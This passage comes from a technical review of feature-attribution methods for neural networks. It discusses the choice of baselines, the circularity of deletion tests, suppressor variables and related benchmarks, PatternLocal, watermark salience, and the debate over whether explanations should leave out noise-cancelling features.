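Requiring an undecided prediction also doesn't determine the baseline, because many inputs can produce one. In the two-dimensional example, if one class has score w·x and the other has score 0, the prediction is undecided for every input with x₁ = x₂. Without the smoothness terms, FRInGe moves along w to the nearest of these inputs, (2.25, 2.25), which is the baseline that credits x₂ with half of the output. This avoids choosing a baseline by hand, but the procedure still selects one of many possible baselines.

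### One neutral baseline or many?

Cui and Fan defend the all-zero input. They argue that we describe a picture by pixel values measured from zero, just as we describe a car's speed relative to the road. They recommend zeros for explaining a single image, though a user may choose another baseline to compare two particular images. They also argue that the baseline should be chosen without regard to the output, because object detectors have several outputs. The position of a box's left edge has no natural zero, and it is extremely hard to find an input that produces a given set of outputs.

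Cui and Fan judge a method by its attribution error, the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output they should explain. On 1,194 images, ODAM, which uses a single gradient, had an average error of 0.98 for the class probabilities of the detector DETR. Integrated gradients from a black image had an error of 0.27 on the network's early features and 0.03 on later ones. For the left edge of the box, the errors were 345, 96 and 29, in the same order.

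The smaller errors show the benefit of averaging gradients along a path, but they aren't evidence for an all-zero baseline, because with enough steps the error approaches zero for any baseline, including a picture of a different object. The analogy with the road also has a weakness, because zero doesn't represent black in every encoding.

Readers can inspect a single fixed baseline, other researchers can reproduce it exactly, and attribution maps of different inputs share the same reference. But one constant rarely represents "nothing" for every feature. Martino and Tschiatschek cite a particle physics study by Bardhan and colleagues in which averaging over ordinary background events gave more meaningful attributions than using zeros. Background events are a natural choice there because physicists look for signals that stand out from them.

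Another argument against artificial baselines is that they lead the path through inputs unlike any in the training data. In the risk example, the point halfway between the patient and zero is a 35-year-old with a blood pressure of 70. Training doesn't constrain a network's gradient at such points, yet the gradient there counts as much toward the attribution as it does anywhere else on the path.

Using real examples as baselines solves only part of this problem. An image halfway between two photographs looks like a double exposure, which is no more natural than a photograph darkened towards black. As *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes, expected gradients also relies on such blends, and researchers disagree about how much they matter. The argument for real examples is stronger for tabular data, because blending two patients' records often produces a plausible record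 for a third.

### Heartbeats, brain waves and weather

In some fields, experts already have a standard point of comparison. Cardiologists compare an electrocardiogram (ECG) with one recorded at rest, whereas an all-zero baseline doesn't correspond to any state of the heart. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) therefore uses the resting ECG as the baseline for a network that recognizes physical exertion.

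The two recordings may start at different moments of the heartbeat. If a spike in one lines up with a flat stretch in the other, the difference is large for reasons that have nothing to do with exertion. Getnet and colleagues slide the resting recording b along the target t by up to one heartbeat and keep the shift p with the largest value of

|Σₖ tₖ bₖ₊ₚ|

This is the matching problem of opposite-class baselines again, here caused by a difference in timing. Shifting a signal can line up the first spikes, but it doesn't correct for a different heart rate. Spikes are 1 second apart at 60 beats a minute and 0.67 seconds apart at 90, so if the first spikes line up, the second ones are a third of a second out. Getnet and colleagues found the highest scores at the P and T waves, the small bumps before and after the main spike. Some of this could reflect differences in timing rather than shape.

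The choice is harder for EEG, which has no comparable resting waveform. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, studied a network that distinguishes 70 patients with depression from 70 healthy people, using two-second recordings from 19 electrodes. They standardized each channel, so a baseline of zeros is a flat line at each channel's average, which no working brain produces.

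Gaussian noise looks more like a brain signal but may be less realistic. The recordings have 200 samples a second, so independent noise spreads its power evenly over frequencies up to 100 Hz. The recordings had been filtered to remove everything above 40 Hz, so about 60% of the noise's power would be at frequencies nearly absent from the training data. Noise with the same spectrum as the recordings would avoid this problem. Recordings of healthy people would too, but the attribution would then explain why the network predicted depression rather than health.

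Šarčević and Frid found that gradient-based methods and methods that alter the input gave substantially similar results for which electrodes mattered, while the results from DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT, were distinctly different. The methods differ in more than their baselines, so the comparison doesn't show which baseline suits EEG.

Forecasting models have no class that could represent "nothing", and a temperature of zero doesn't represent it either, because zero is an ordinary temperature. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses the Lorenz-63 system to study this problem. The system consists of three equations that behave chaotically, much like a simplified weather system. A small network learned to predict its state (x, y, z) a short time ahead almost perfectly.

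Several states could serve as a baseline. The system stays still at (0, 0, 0) and at (8.5, 8.5, 27) and (−8.5, −8.5, 27), the centres of the two lobes that its path circles. A fourth candidate is the average state, which an all-zero input represents because the network's inputs are standardized. This state is at x = 0 and y = 0 with z at about 23.5, and the equations imply that a path starting anywhere off the line x = y = 0 never reaches it.

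Because the equations are known, the researchers could calculate the correct attributions. They did this separately for methods with a built-in reference and methods with a chosen baseline, and concluded that the two families are suited to different questions. The network's attributions could be furthest from the correct ones where its forecasts were best, so an accurate forecast does not guarantee a physically realistic explanation.

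### Text

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, so a baseline for text must also consist of embeddings. No embedding is an obvious equivalent of a black pixel, and the usual candidates all have drawbacks.

An embedding of zeros is simple, and Sundararajan and colleagues used it for text, but it normally corresponds to no token, so the model has never received it as input. A padding token, which fills short texts up to a fixed length, is part of the vocabulary. But models are usually trained with padding excluded from the computation, so its embedding may be close to arbitrary. A mask token is more suitable for models trained to predict hidden words, because it stands for an unknown word. Even these models are rarely or never given a text in which every word is masked, and most of the models behind chatbots have no mask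 token.

A user can answer a narrower question by using a contrasting prompt as the baseline. To explain why a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", they can use "The capital of Italy is" and attribute the difference between the scores of "Paris" and "Rome". Both prompts are natural text, although the embeddings between "France" and "Italy" may not correspond to any word. The shared words score zero, so the map can't show whether "capital" mattered. A baseline that replaces "capital" with "currency" would test that. The prompts also have to line up token by token, or the method will compare unrelated words.

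Sarpong and Commey also list a paraphrase as a possible reference for a sentence. Since a paraphrase keeps the meaning, the scores would measure only the effect of the wording. They would help test whether a model is sensitive to style, but not find the words that made a review positive. Sarpong and Commey consider attribution for large language models largely an open problem, partly because it is unclear whether the unit of explanation should be a token, a phrase or a whole document.

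### Why deletion tests can't settle the choice

Deletion and insertion tests don't provide an independent way to choose the best baseline, because both need a replacement value, which is itself a baseline. A deletion test, such as the patch test, removes the highest-scoring features first. An insertion test starts from a reference input and restores those features first.

In the risk example, testing a ranking by replacing inputs supports whichever baseline supplies the replacement values. Replacing the blood pressure with zero lowers the score from 210 to 70, while replacing the age with zero lowers it only to 140, which agrees with the zero baseline's ranking of blood pressure first. Replacing the age with the average patient's value lowers the score to 180, while replacing the blood pressure with its average lowers it only to 195, which agrees with the average baseline's ranking of age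 first.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version for linear models. If the deletion test replaces features with zeros, gradient times input and integrated gradients are among the optimal methods. If the test adds uniform noise to the features, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal, because the average effect of the noise on the output depends only on a feature's weight, not its value.

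They found the same instability in a deep network, ResNet-50, when they scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images. The replacement values included constants, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels, and the deletion ranking of the methods changed considerably with the value used. This dependence may also be why blurred baselines did well in the tests described earlier. Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge that their blur-based tests may have favoured Blur Integrated Gradients.

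The insertion ranking was more stable, but its stability came from a flaw in the test. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from more normal images. Picard and colleagues explain that an insertion test starts from an entirely artificial image, so the method that restores a recognizable picture fastest scores highest.

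A good replacement value should remove information without making the image abnormal. Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing values they tried did both well. Filling the gap with realistic content can fail to remove any information. If a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, a program that fills in the missing background will put snow there again. Picard and colleagues instead computed an image for each network that brings the activations before its last layer close to zero, which offered a better compromise between the two aims. The circularity remains, however, because an attribution method that used the same image as its baseline could again have an advantage.

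Another option is retraining, which means removing the highest-scoring features from all the data, training a new network, and measuring how much accuracy drops. Because the new network is trained on data containing the replacement values, they are no longer abnormal inputs. But it can also learn to use other features. If two features carry the same information and the original network used only one, removing that one barely reduces the new network's accuracy, so a correct attribution looks wrong.

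Deletion tests are still useful for comparing methods that share a baseline. To compare baselines, researchers should at least repeat the test with several replacement values, including some that match none of the candidate baselines.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if researchers don't state the baseline or present the result as the one true attribution. Their ten-item checklist for attribution studies includes the baseline or the distribution it comes from. Several of the other items also affect what the comparison means. For the reference, a report should give:

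- the baseline itself, in the original units or as a picture, and the reason for choosing it
- the output that the scores explain (a class score, a probability or a difference between two classes) and its value at both the input and the baseline
- for a distribution, where the samples came from, how many there were, and how much the scores varied between them
- the path, the number of steps and the remaining gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output
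- any processing before display, such as taking absolute values, which hides whether a feature raised or lowered the output
- the replacement value in any deletion or insertion test, and whether it matches the baseline

For a simple model, you can say most of this in a sentence or two: "The average patient in the training data is 40 years old, has a blood pressure of 125 and scores 165. This patient scores 45 points more, 30 from age and 15 from blood pressure."

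## Do attribution methods credit features that carry no information about the target?

Nobody knows exactly which pixels of a photograph carry information about its label, so researchers often judge heat maps indirectly, by erasing pixels or randomizing the network's weights. Simulated data allow a more direct test, because researchers choose which features depend on the target and can check what scores a method gives to the others.

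### Two features and an exact answer

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* works out the scores of many methods for a noisier version of the two-dimensional example. The target z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed, with variances s₁² and s₂² and correlation c. The feature x₂ is a suppressor, because it is independent of the target but reveals something about the noise in x₁. The best possible classifier decides by the sign of w·x, with weights

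w₁ = α and w₂ = −α c s₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (c s₁/s₂)²)

The factor α only scales w to length 1. With s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the ratio c s₁/s₂ is 1.01 and the weights are (0.70, −0.71), so the uninformative feature gets the larger weight in absolute value. Adding this feature raises the classifier's accuracy from 87% with x₁ alone to 97%.

The pattern, which is the covariance of each feature with the output, gives x₂ exactly zero:

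cov[x₂, w·x] = w₁ c s₁s₂ + w₂ s₂² = α c s₁s₂ − α c s₁s₂ = 0

For x₁, the paper gives α s₁²(1 − c²), or 0.202, which counts only the noise's covariance with the output. The signal in x₁ also varies with the output and adds α, or 0.703, so the full covariance is 0.905. The value of zero for x₂ is correct whether or not the signal is included.

The table shows the results of the formulas for the input (2, 1), which has a target of 1 and noise of (1, 1). The classifier's output is 0.69. The last row is an average over all inputs.

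| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, DeConvNet, Guided Backprop | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Gradient times input, LRP z-rule | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Shapley values, unknown features drawn independently | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Shapley values, unknown features inferred from known ones | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.69 | 0 |
| Pixel flipping (increase in mean squared error) | 1.02 | 0.25 |

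For a linear model, integrated gradients gives feature j the score wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ), where x′ is the baseline, so x₂ scores zero if the baseline has the same noise as the input. The paper instead gives a formula with squared feature values and concludes that x₂ gets a nonzero score from any baseline other than the input itself. That conclusion does hold for the usual baselines.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a feature's effect on the output over all the orders in which the features could become known. Computing them requires an assumption about the output when some features are unknown. SHAP, the best-known implementation, usually draws the unknown features from the data as if they were independent of the known ones. For a linear model, each feature's score is then its weight times its value minus its average. Integrated gradients gives the same scores when the baseline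 is the average input.

The alternative is to infer the unknown features from the known ones. If x₂ = 1 becomes known first, the expected noise in x₁ is 1.01. The classifier subtracts exactly this amount, so the expected output stays at 0. If x₁ = 2 becomes known first, the expected output is 0.95, and learning x₂ then lowers it to 0.69. The suppressor's score is the average of the two changes, 0 and −0.26, which is −0.13. Taking the correlation into account shrinks the score but doesn't make it zero.

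Shapley values can also divide a model's accuracy among its features, instead of a single output. If we fit a separate linear regression to each set of features, x₁ alone explains 56% of the variance of the target, x₂ alone explains none, and the two together explain 78%. The suppressor, x₂, receives half of the increase from adding it to x₁, or 11 percentage points. A shortcut that avoids refitting multiplies each feature's weight by its correlation with the target, which gives x₂ zero.

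Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change that would flip a decision, also change the suppressor, x₂. The point on the decision boundary closest to (2, 1) is (1.51, 1.49), so the explanation changes x₂ by as much as x₁. Changing x₂ in the real world would have no effect on the target.

The methods that give x₂ a score of zero all use statistics of the data as well as the model. But using such statistics isn't sufficient, because the second kind of Shapley value also uses them and gives x₂ a nonzero score.

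### Pixel flipping rewards credit for suppressors

Pixel flipping is a deletion test, like the patch test. The paper models removing a feature by setting its weight to zero. Removing x₂ raises the mean squared error by α²c²s₁² = 0.25, from 0.23 to 0.48, because x₂ no longer cancels the shared noise in x₁. Permutation importance, which instead shuffles a feature's values among the inputs, gives x₂ a score of 0.51, twice the increase from deletion, because the shuffled values also add their own noise.

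Maps that credit x₂ therefore score better on deletion tests, so researchers who use these tests to choose between attribution methods will tend to choose methods that credit suppressors.

These formulas apply to a linear classifier and a suppressor that carries no information about the target. If a suppressor carries a trace of the signal, the researchers say that its score shouldn't be zero, but that it isn't clear which score would be correct.

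### Simulated images

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* had already tested many of these methods on simulated images of 8 × 8 pixels. Each image was a sum of three components:

x = λ₁ a y + λ₂ d ρ + λ₃ η

The label y was 1 or −1. The signal pattern a had one blob in the upper left corner and another, with the opposite sign, in the lower left. The distractor pattern d had blobs in the upper left and upper right, and its strength ρ was random. The last component, η, was noise correlated between pixels. Since the signal was only in the left half, any score in the right half was a false positive.

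The researchers generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images for each of five signal strengths (λ₁ between 0 and 0.08). They trained a logistic regression and an equivalent single-layer network on 800 images from each set. At the highest signal strength, both models classified the remaining images almost perfectly.

The AUROC measured how well a map separated the informative pixels from the rest. It is the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel has a larger absolute score than a randomly chosen uninformative one, so a random map has an AUROC of 0.5. A second measure was the proportion of the highest scores that belonged to informative pixels. This avoids penalizing a map for leaving out informative pixels that the model doesn't use.

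At the highest signal strength, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and the linear pattern came close to a perfect AUROC. SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition and LRP did moderately well. Permutation importance stayed at about 0.6, as did LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the input. Permutation importance and LRP gave much higher scores to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, than to the lower left corner, which contained only the signal.

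In a harder version, the signal was only in the upper left corner, where the distractor covered it completely. The classifiers then had to rely more on the upper right corner to remove the distractor. For the methods that credit suppressors, a considerably smaller proportion of the highest-scoring pixels was informative.

The design favours pattern-based methods in two ways. First, it defines the informative pixels as those where a is not zero, and the linear pattern is an estimate of a. Second, the signal is in the same place in every image, so a program that printed one correct map for every input would have scored perfectly. For a single-layer model, PatternAttribution's maps differ only in scale and sign, and the researchers noticed that its maps for single images barely resembled those images. The simulations show that PatternAttribution can ignore a suppressor, but they don't test whether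 it can find a signal whose position varies between images.

### When no pixel is informative on its own

XAI-TRIS, a benchmark that Clark, Wilming and Haufe published in 2024, includes tasks that a linear model can't solve. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, generated 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels for each version of the benchmark. The images contain tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from the game Tetris, on a noisy background:

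- **LIN.** One class has a T-shape near the top left, and the other has an L-shape near the bottom right.
- **XOR.** Both shapes are in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background. In one class they match, and in the other they differ.
- **RIGID.** The class again depends on the shape, but the shape can be anywhere and in any of four orientations.

Each task has a version with independent noise in every pixel and another with blurred noise. Blurring turns pixels near a shape into suppressors. They share noise with the pixels inside the shape, so a network can use them to remove that noise.

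In the XOR task, each shape is bright or dark equally often in both classes, so any single pixel of the T is statistically independent of the label. The two earlier papers count a feature as important only if it depends statistically on the target, and by this rule no pixel in the XOR task is important. XAI-TRIS instead counts the pixels that the shapes occupy as important. This choice is sensible, but it requires a broader definition of "no information about the target" in nonlinear tasks. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* acknowledges that its definition would need to change for such cases.

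Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternNet and PatternAttribution showed weaknesses on the benchmark's nonlinear tasks, despite near-perfect results on linear data. This may be because, as described earlier, any noise left in a hidden neuron's output also enters its pattern.

Two simple edge detectors, the Sobel and Laplace filters, did better than more advanced methods in settings with suppressors, although they don't use the network. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this to the shapes' sharp edges. The blurring also helps the filters, since it spreads the background noise over about ten pixels and the shapes' outlines over only 1.5, so most of the sharp edges in such an image belong to a shape. The filters therefore succeed because of how the images were made, and their success isn't evidence of how a network classifies them.

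### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues propose PatternLocal, which applies the linear pattern to a small part of a nonlinear model. To explain the output for one input, it goes through the following steps:

1. Fit a linear model with weights w to the network's behaviour around the input. LIME can supply these weights, and so can the gradient.
2. Apply this linear model, called the surrogate, to the training data. This gives an output ỹ = w·x for every training example.
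3. Weight each training example by its closeness to the input.
4. Regress each feature on ỹ, using these weights. The slopes are the scores:

a = cov[x, ỹ] / (var[ỹ] + λ)

The constant λ stabilizes the result when few training examples are nearby. The method can use patches of pixels instead of single pixels to reduce the number of features. The regression uses the surrogate's output rather than the true label because the aim is to explain the model.

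The paper illustrates the method with three features:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The label is the sign of s₁s₂, where s₁, s₂ and d are independent. A perfect model can compute (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂), so the suppressor x₃ has a nonzero weight unless s₁ = s₂. For example, if s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, the gradient is (−1, 2, 3), and the suppressor has the largest weight.

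When PatternLocal applies these weights to the training data, d cancels:

ỹ = −(s₁ + d) + 2(s₂ − d) + 3d = −s₁ + 2s₂

The surrogate's output is therefore unrelated to x₃. If s₁, s₂ and d each have variance 1, the variance of ỹ is 5 and the scores are (−0.2, 0.4, 0). In a simulation with 2,500 inputs, PatternLocal's scores for x₃ were almost zero on average, while LIME, SHAP and the gradient gave x₃ substantial scores.

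However, the proof that x₃ gets exactly zero uses the covariances of the whole data set. It ignores the third step, which gives nearby examples more weight. Selecting examples close to the input makes s₁, s₂ and d dependent on one another, because only some combinations of them produce similar features. With Gaussian weights, the scores for the same input depend on the width of the neighbourhood:

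| Width of the neighbourhood | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| One standard deviation of s₁ | −0.08 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Very narrow | −0.07 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

In a very narrow neighbourhood, the weighted examples scatter equally in all directions, so the pattern points the same way as the gradient. The choice of width is therefore a compromise between describing the data near the input and removing the suppressor.

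### How well PatternLocal did

Gjølbye and colleagues compared the methods on XAI-TRIS by how far the scores would have to move across the image to match the true shape, and by what share of the total score lay outside that shape. For a fully connected network, PatternLocal was clearly the best method on the XOR task and on RIGID with independent noise. On RIGID with blurred noise, it beat the other attribution methods but was comparable to or worse than the Sobel and Laplace filters.

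In another experiment on the XOR task, they kept the signal strength fixed and gradually replaced independent noise with blurred noise. Every other method got worse, while PatternLocal stayed stable. This is good evidence that PatternLocal's advantage comes from handling suppressors.

The comparison somewhat favoured PatternLocal. The researchers tuned each method's settings to match the true shapes on validation images, which nobody could do in a real application. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, including the width of the neighbourhood, while several other methods had none. For integrated gradients, they tuned the number of steps and the integral approximation method, but not the baseline.

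The second benchmark consisted of brain scans with artificial lesions. These are some of the results, where lower is better in every column:

| Method | Distance, all scores | Share outside lesions, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Share outside lesions, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
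| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 95% | 0.276 | 100% |

With all scores included, PatternLocal did worse than integrated gradients and both filters. When only scores above 0.9 (on a scale up to 1) were kept, it had the smallest distance. Integrated gradients still placed a larger share of its scores inside the lesions on average, but this share varied greatly between images. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute PatternLocal's weaker results partly to the patches, which were too coarse to follow the lesions' outlines.

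PatternLocal also needs training data in which each feature represents the same thing in every example. This is roughly true of brain scans in a standard position. In ordinary photographs, a pixel might show a dog's ear in one picture and a lawn in another, so regressing its value on the surrogate's output makes little sense.

### Watermarks in photographs

In a well-known success of attribution, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in images for a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. The watermark turned out to be more common in one class than in the other. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked in *Feature salience* whether LRP had highlighted the watermark because the classifier relied on it or simply because it stood out.

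They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and created three versions of the training data. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a clue to the class. In the balanced version, half of each class had it, so it carried no information about the class. The third version had no watermarks. The researchers trained convolutional networks on each and measured their accuracy as an AUROC, here the probability that a network ranks a random dog photograph above a random cat photograph as a likely dog:

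| Training data | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows that the networks trained on confounded data relied on the watermark, since they became much less accurate once it no longer predicted the target.

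Clark and colleagues then computed heat maps for the same test photographs with and without the watermark. They used DeConvNet, integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, and GradientSHAP, which is similar to expected gradients. For each map, they divided the average absolute score in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was typically about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, regardless of how they had trained the network.

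Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the training data had been confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. The difference between confounded and balanced training was statistically significant and in the expected direction, but far too small for someone looking at a heat map to tell which kind of network had produced it. Watermarks scored highest in the networks trained without them, so novelty probably contributes to the scores.

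A second study varied the brightness of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In the confounded version, the researchers darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these images had an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 on balanced images. Yet for every method except DeConvNet, the lightness channel's share of the attribution score depended mainly on the test image's brightness, not on whether brightness had predicted the class in training.

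### Salience or a hidden reference?

Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to salient features, which stand out through high intensity or contrast. One of their experiments suggests a more specific cause for several of the methods. They inverted the numbers that represent colours, so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark, and trained new networks. The photographs looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. But in the maps from GradientSHAP and from LRP with the ε-rule (the z-rule with a small stabilizing constant), the watermark now lowered the scores in its area instead of raising them. Integrated gradients did the same for the networks trained with watermarks.

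We would expect this from methods that measure each pixel from zero. Suppose a watermark pixel has a value of 0.9, a background pixel has a value of 0.3, and the gradient is equally large at both. The watermark pixel gets three times the score of the background pixel. After the inversion, the values are 0.1 and 0.7, and the watermark pixel gets only a seventh of the background pixel's score. DeConvNet doesn't multiply by the input, and its scores for the watermark went up with either encoding. Much of the apparent bias toward bright features may therefore come from the zero reference, and other baselines might have given different results.

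Using absolute scores also limits the conclusion. Suppose two pixels of the watermark get scores of 3 and 3 in a network that treats the watermark as evidence for "dog", and 3 and −3 in a network that cancels its effect. The absolute scores are identical, but the signed scores sum to 6 in the first network and 0 in the second. Summing the signed scores over the watermark might have separated the two kinds of network better than the researchers' measure did.

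A high score for an uninformative watermark can correctly reflect its effect on the network. When watermarks appeared, the accuracy of networks trained without them fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced images, so the watermarks did affect their outputs. The study used only one type of convolutional network and didn't control how much information the animals themselves contained.

A high score on a watermark, computed with default settings, is still poor evidence that a network uses the watermark as a shortcut. Retraining the network on balanced data, or testing it on images without the watermark, gives much clearer evidence. Clark and colleagues add that benchmarks with conspicuous artificial lesions may make attribution methods look better than they are, because a method that gives conspicuous features high scores will find such lesions whether or not the network uses them.

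### Regions that help in one context and hurt in another

*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) uses "distractor" in a different sense. Its contextual distractor is a region that lowers a class's score when added to the rest of the complete image. In the cases studied, the same region raises the score when little else is visible. Such a region can carry information about the target. In the first experiment, a red marker was on every dog image, 30% of the cat images and none of the bird images, so it was evidence for "dog" and against "bird". It raised the score for "cat" when most of a cat image was hidden, and lowered it when the cat was clearly visible.

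Shapley values average a region's effect over all subsets of the other regions, so a region can get a high attribution even if it lowers the model's score for the complete image. Nagarajan and colleagues compare Shapley values with the least core, another idea from game theory. The least core divides the total score so that every group of regions gets at least what it would score alone, minus the smallest possible shortfall. A region's attribution can therefore exceed its effect on the otherwise complete image by at most this shortfall.

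In a photograph of a stove, adding the fire when most of the stove was already visible lowered the network's score for "stove" from 9.00 to 7.80. Shapley values still gave the fire 3.60, while the least core gave it 0.85. In a photograph of a flagpole, adding the flag lowered the score from 9.87 to 7.05, yet Shapley values gave the flag 3.76 and the least core gave it 1.77. The researchers chose regions whose effect changed sign, so these examples don't show how common such regions are. They hid parts of each image by replacing them with a fixed baseline, so both sets of scores also depend on that baseline.

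## Should an explanation leave out what a model uses only to remove noise?

Benchmarks with simulated data count any nonzero score on a suppressor as an error. This is fair if an attribution should find the features that carry information about the target. But if it should describe the model, it should include the suppressor, because the model predicts worse without it.

### The statistical association property

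Stefan Haufe's research group argues for leaving suppressors out. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues define the statistical association property (SAP). An attribution method has this property if, for every feature xⱼ and target y,

xⱼ has a (statistically significant) nonzero score ⇒ xⱼ and y are statistically dependent

The target here is the true label, not the model's output. The implication runs in one direction only, so a method that gives every feature a score of zero has the property too. Haufe and colleagues call the SAP necessary but not sufficient. Their argument has four steps:

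1. People use attributions to check models and data, to make scientific discoveries, and to decide what to change.
2. For each of these purposes, they take a high score to mean that the feature is associated with the target.
3. Popular methods give high scores to suppressors, which are not associated with the target.
4. People who use these methods for these purposes will therefore draw false conclusions.

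For example, a radiologist who sees high scores on tissue known to be unrelated to cancer may reject a good model.

The second step is the weak point because it holds for some purposes but not others. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention a developer who wants to remove unused inputs and therefore needs to know every feature the model uses. In the two-feature classifier described earlier, removing the suppressor would lower accuracy, so a map that left it out would mislead this developer.

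### The case for keeping suppressors in

In the opposing argument, a trained model is a function that turns numbers into an output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a real feature, such as a patient's age, from the number entered into the model. Changing one entry leaves the others as they are, even if the real features influence one another. The entries cause the output, regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world. If changing an entry changes the output, the entry matters to the model, and an attribution map that scores it zero misdescribes the model.

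Janzing and colleagues apply this argument to the two kinds of Shapley value described earlier. Interventional values draw unknown features independently of the known ones, while observational (or conditional) values infer them from the known ones. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two are always equal in the data, and are 0 or 1 equally often. For the input (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above average. The interventional values are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, while the observational values are 0.25 each. In the observational case, x₂ receives credit because knowing it reveals x₁, even though the model ignores x₂.

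The SAP also conflicts with Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that a feature get a nonzero score if changing it alone from its baseline value changes the output. When that feature is a suppressor, the SAP requires a score of zero, so no method can always satisfy both.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) takes a middle position, recommending interventional values for explaining a particular model and observational values for learning about the world. Observational values are "true to the data" in this sense but still lack the SAP, because they also give suppressors nonzero scores, as *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* shows. Janzing's and Chen's papers appeared before Haufe's group formulated the SAP, so they don't address it directly.

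### A thermometer that reads too low

In the simplest example from Haufe and colleagues, a feature x₁ equals y − x₂, where x₂ is independent of the target y. The model x₁ + x₂ therefore recovers y exactly. For instance, y could be the temperature, x₁ the reading of a thermometer that reads too low, and x₂ the size of its error. If the temperature is 20 degrees and the error is 2, the thermometer shows 18 and the model adds the 2 back.

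Whether changing x₂ affects the output depends on what changes:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| The thermometer's error grows to 5 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Someone changes only the entry for x₂ to 5 | 18 | 5 | 23 |

Haufe and colleagues write that intervening on x₂ would not affect the model's output. This is true if the intervention changes the thermometer, because x₁ changes with it. But Janzing and colleagues have in mind changing only the entry x₂, which does affect the output.

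The input (18, 5) is ordinary. A thermometer with an error of 5 shows 18 when the temperature is 23, and the model outputs 23. So the common objection that changing one entry at a time can create unrealistic inputs doesn't apply here. Sarpong and Commey attribute this objection to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who argued that interventional values can be implausibly large for strongly correlated features as a result.

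So the model does use x₂, to keep the thermometer's error out of the output. Haufe's group also uses the word "use" in this way. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) describes suppressors as uninformative about the target "but used by model".

Whether x₂ gets a nonzero score depends on the reference. The reference (0, 0) represents an accurate thermometer at 0 degrees and gives scores of (18, 2). The reference (−2, 2) represents the same faulty thermometer at 0 degrees and gives scores of (20, 0). Both pairs of scores sum to 20. Leaving out the suppressor amounts to comparing the input with a reference that has the same noise.

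### When the noise changes after deployment

Suppose someone replaces the thermometer with an accurate one but forgets to update the entry for x₂. At 20 degrees the new thermometer shows 20, but the model still adds 2 and outputs 22. A pattern-based map computed from the training data gives x₂ a score of zero, so it doesn't reveal this error. The score would also be zero if the model had to multiply x₂ by 10 to correct the reading, even though an outdated entry would then cause ten times the error.

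Relying on a suppressor can even be worse than ignoring it. Suppose the new thermometer has errors of its own, unrelated to the entries for x₂, and that the temperature, the old errors and the new errors each have a variance of 1 and an average of zero. The model's mean squared error is then 2, because its output contains both kinds of error. A model that output x₁ alone would have a mean squared error of 1.

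The same could happen to the model that corrects blood pressure for age. If many older patients start taking a drug that removes the age-related rise in blood pressure, the model will still correct for the rise and underestimate their risk.

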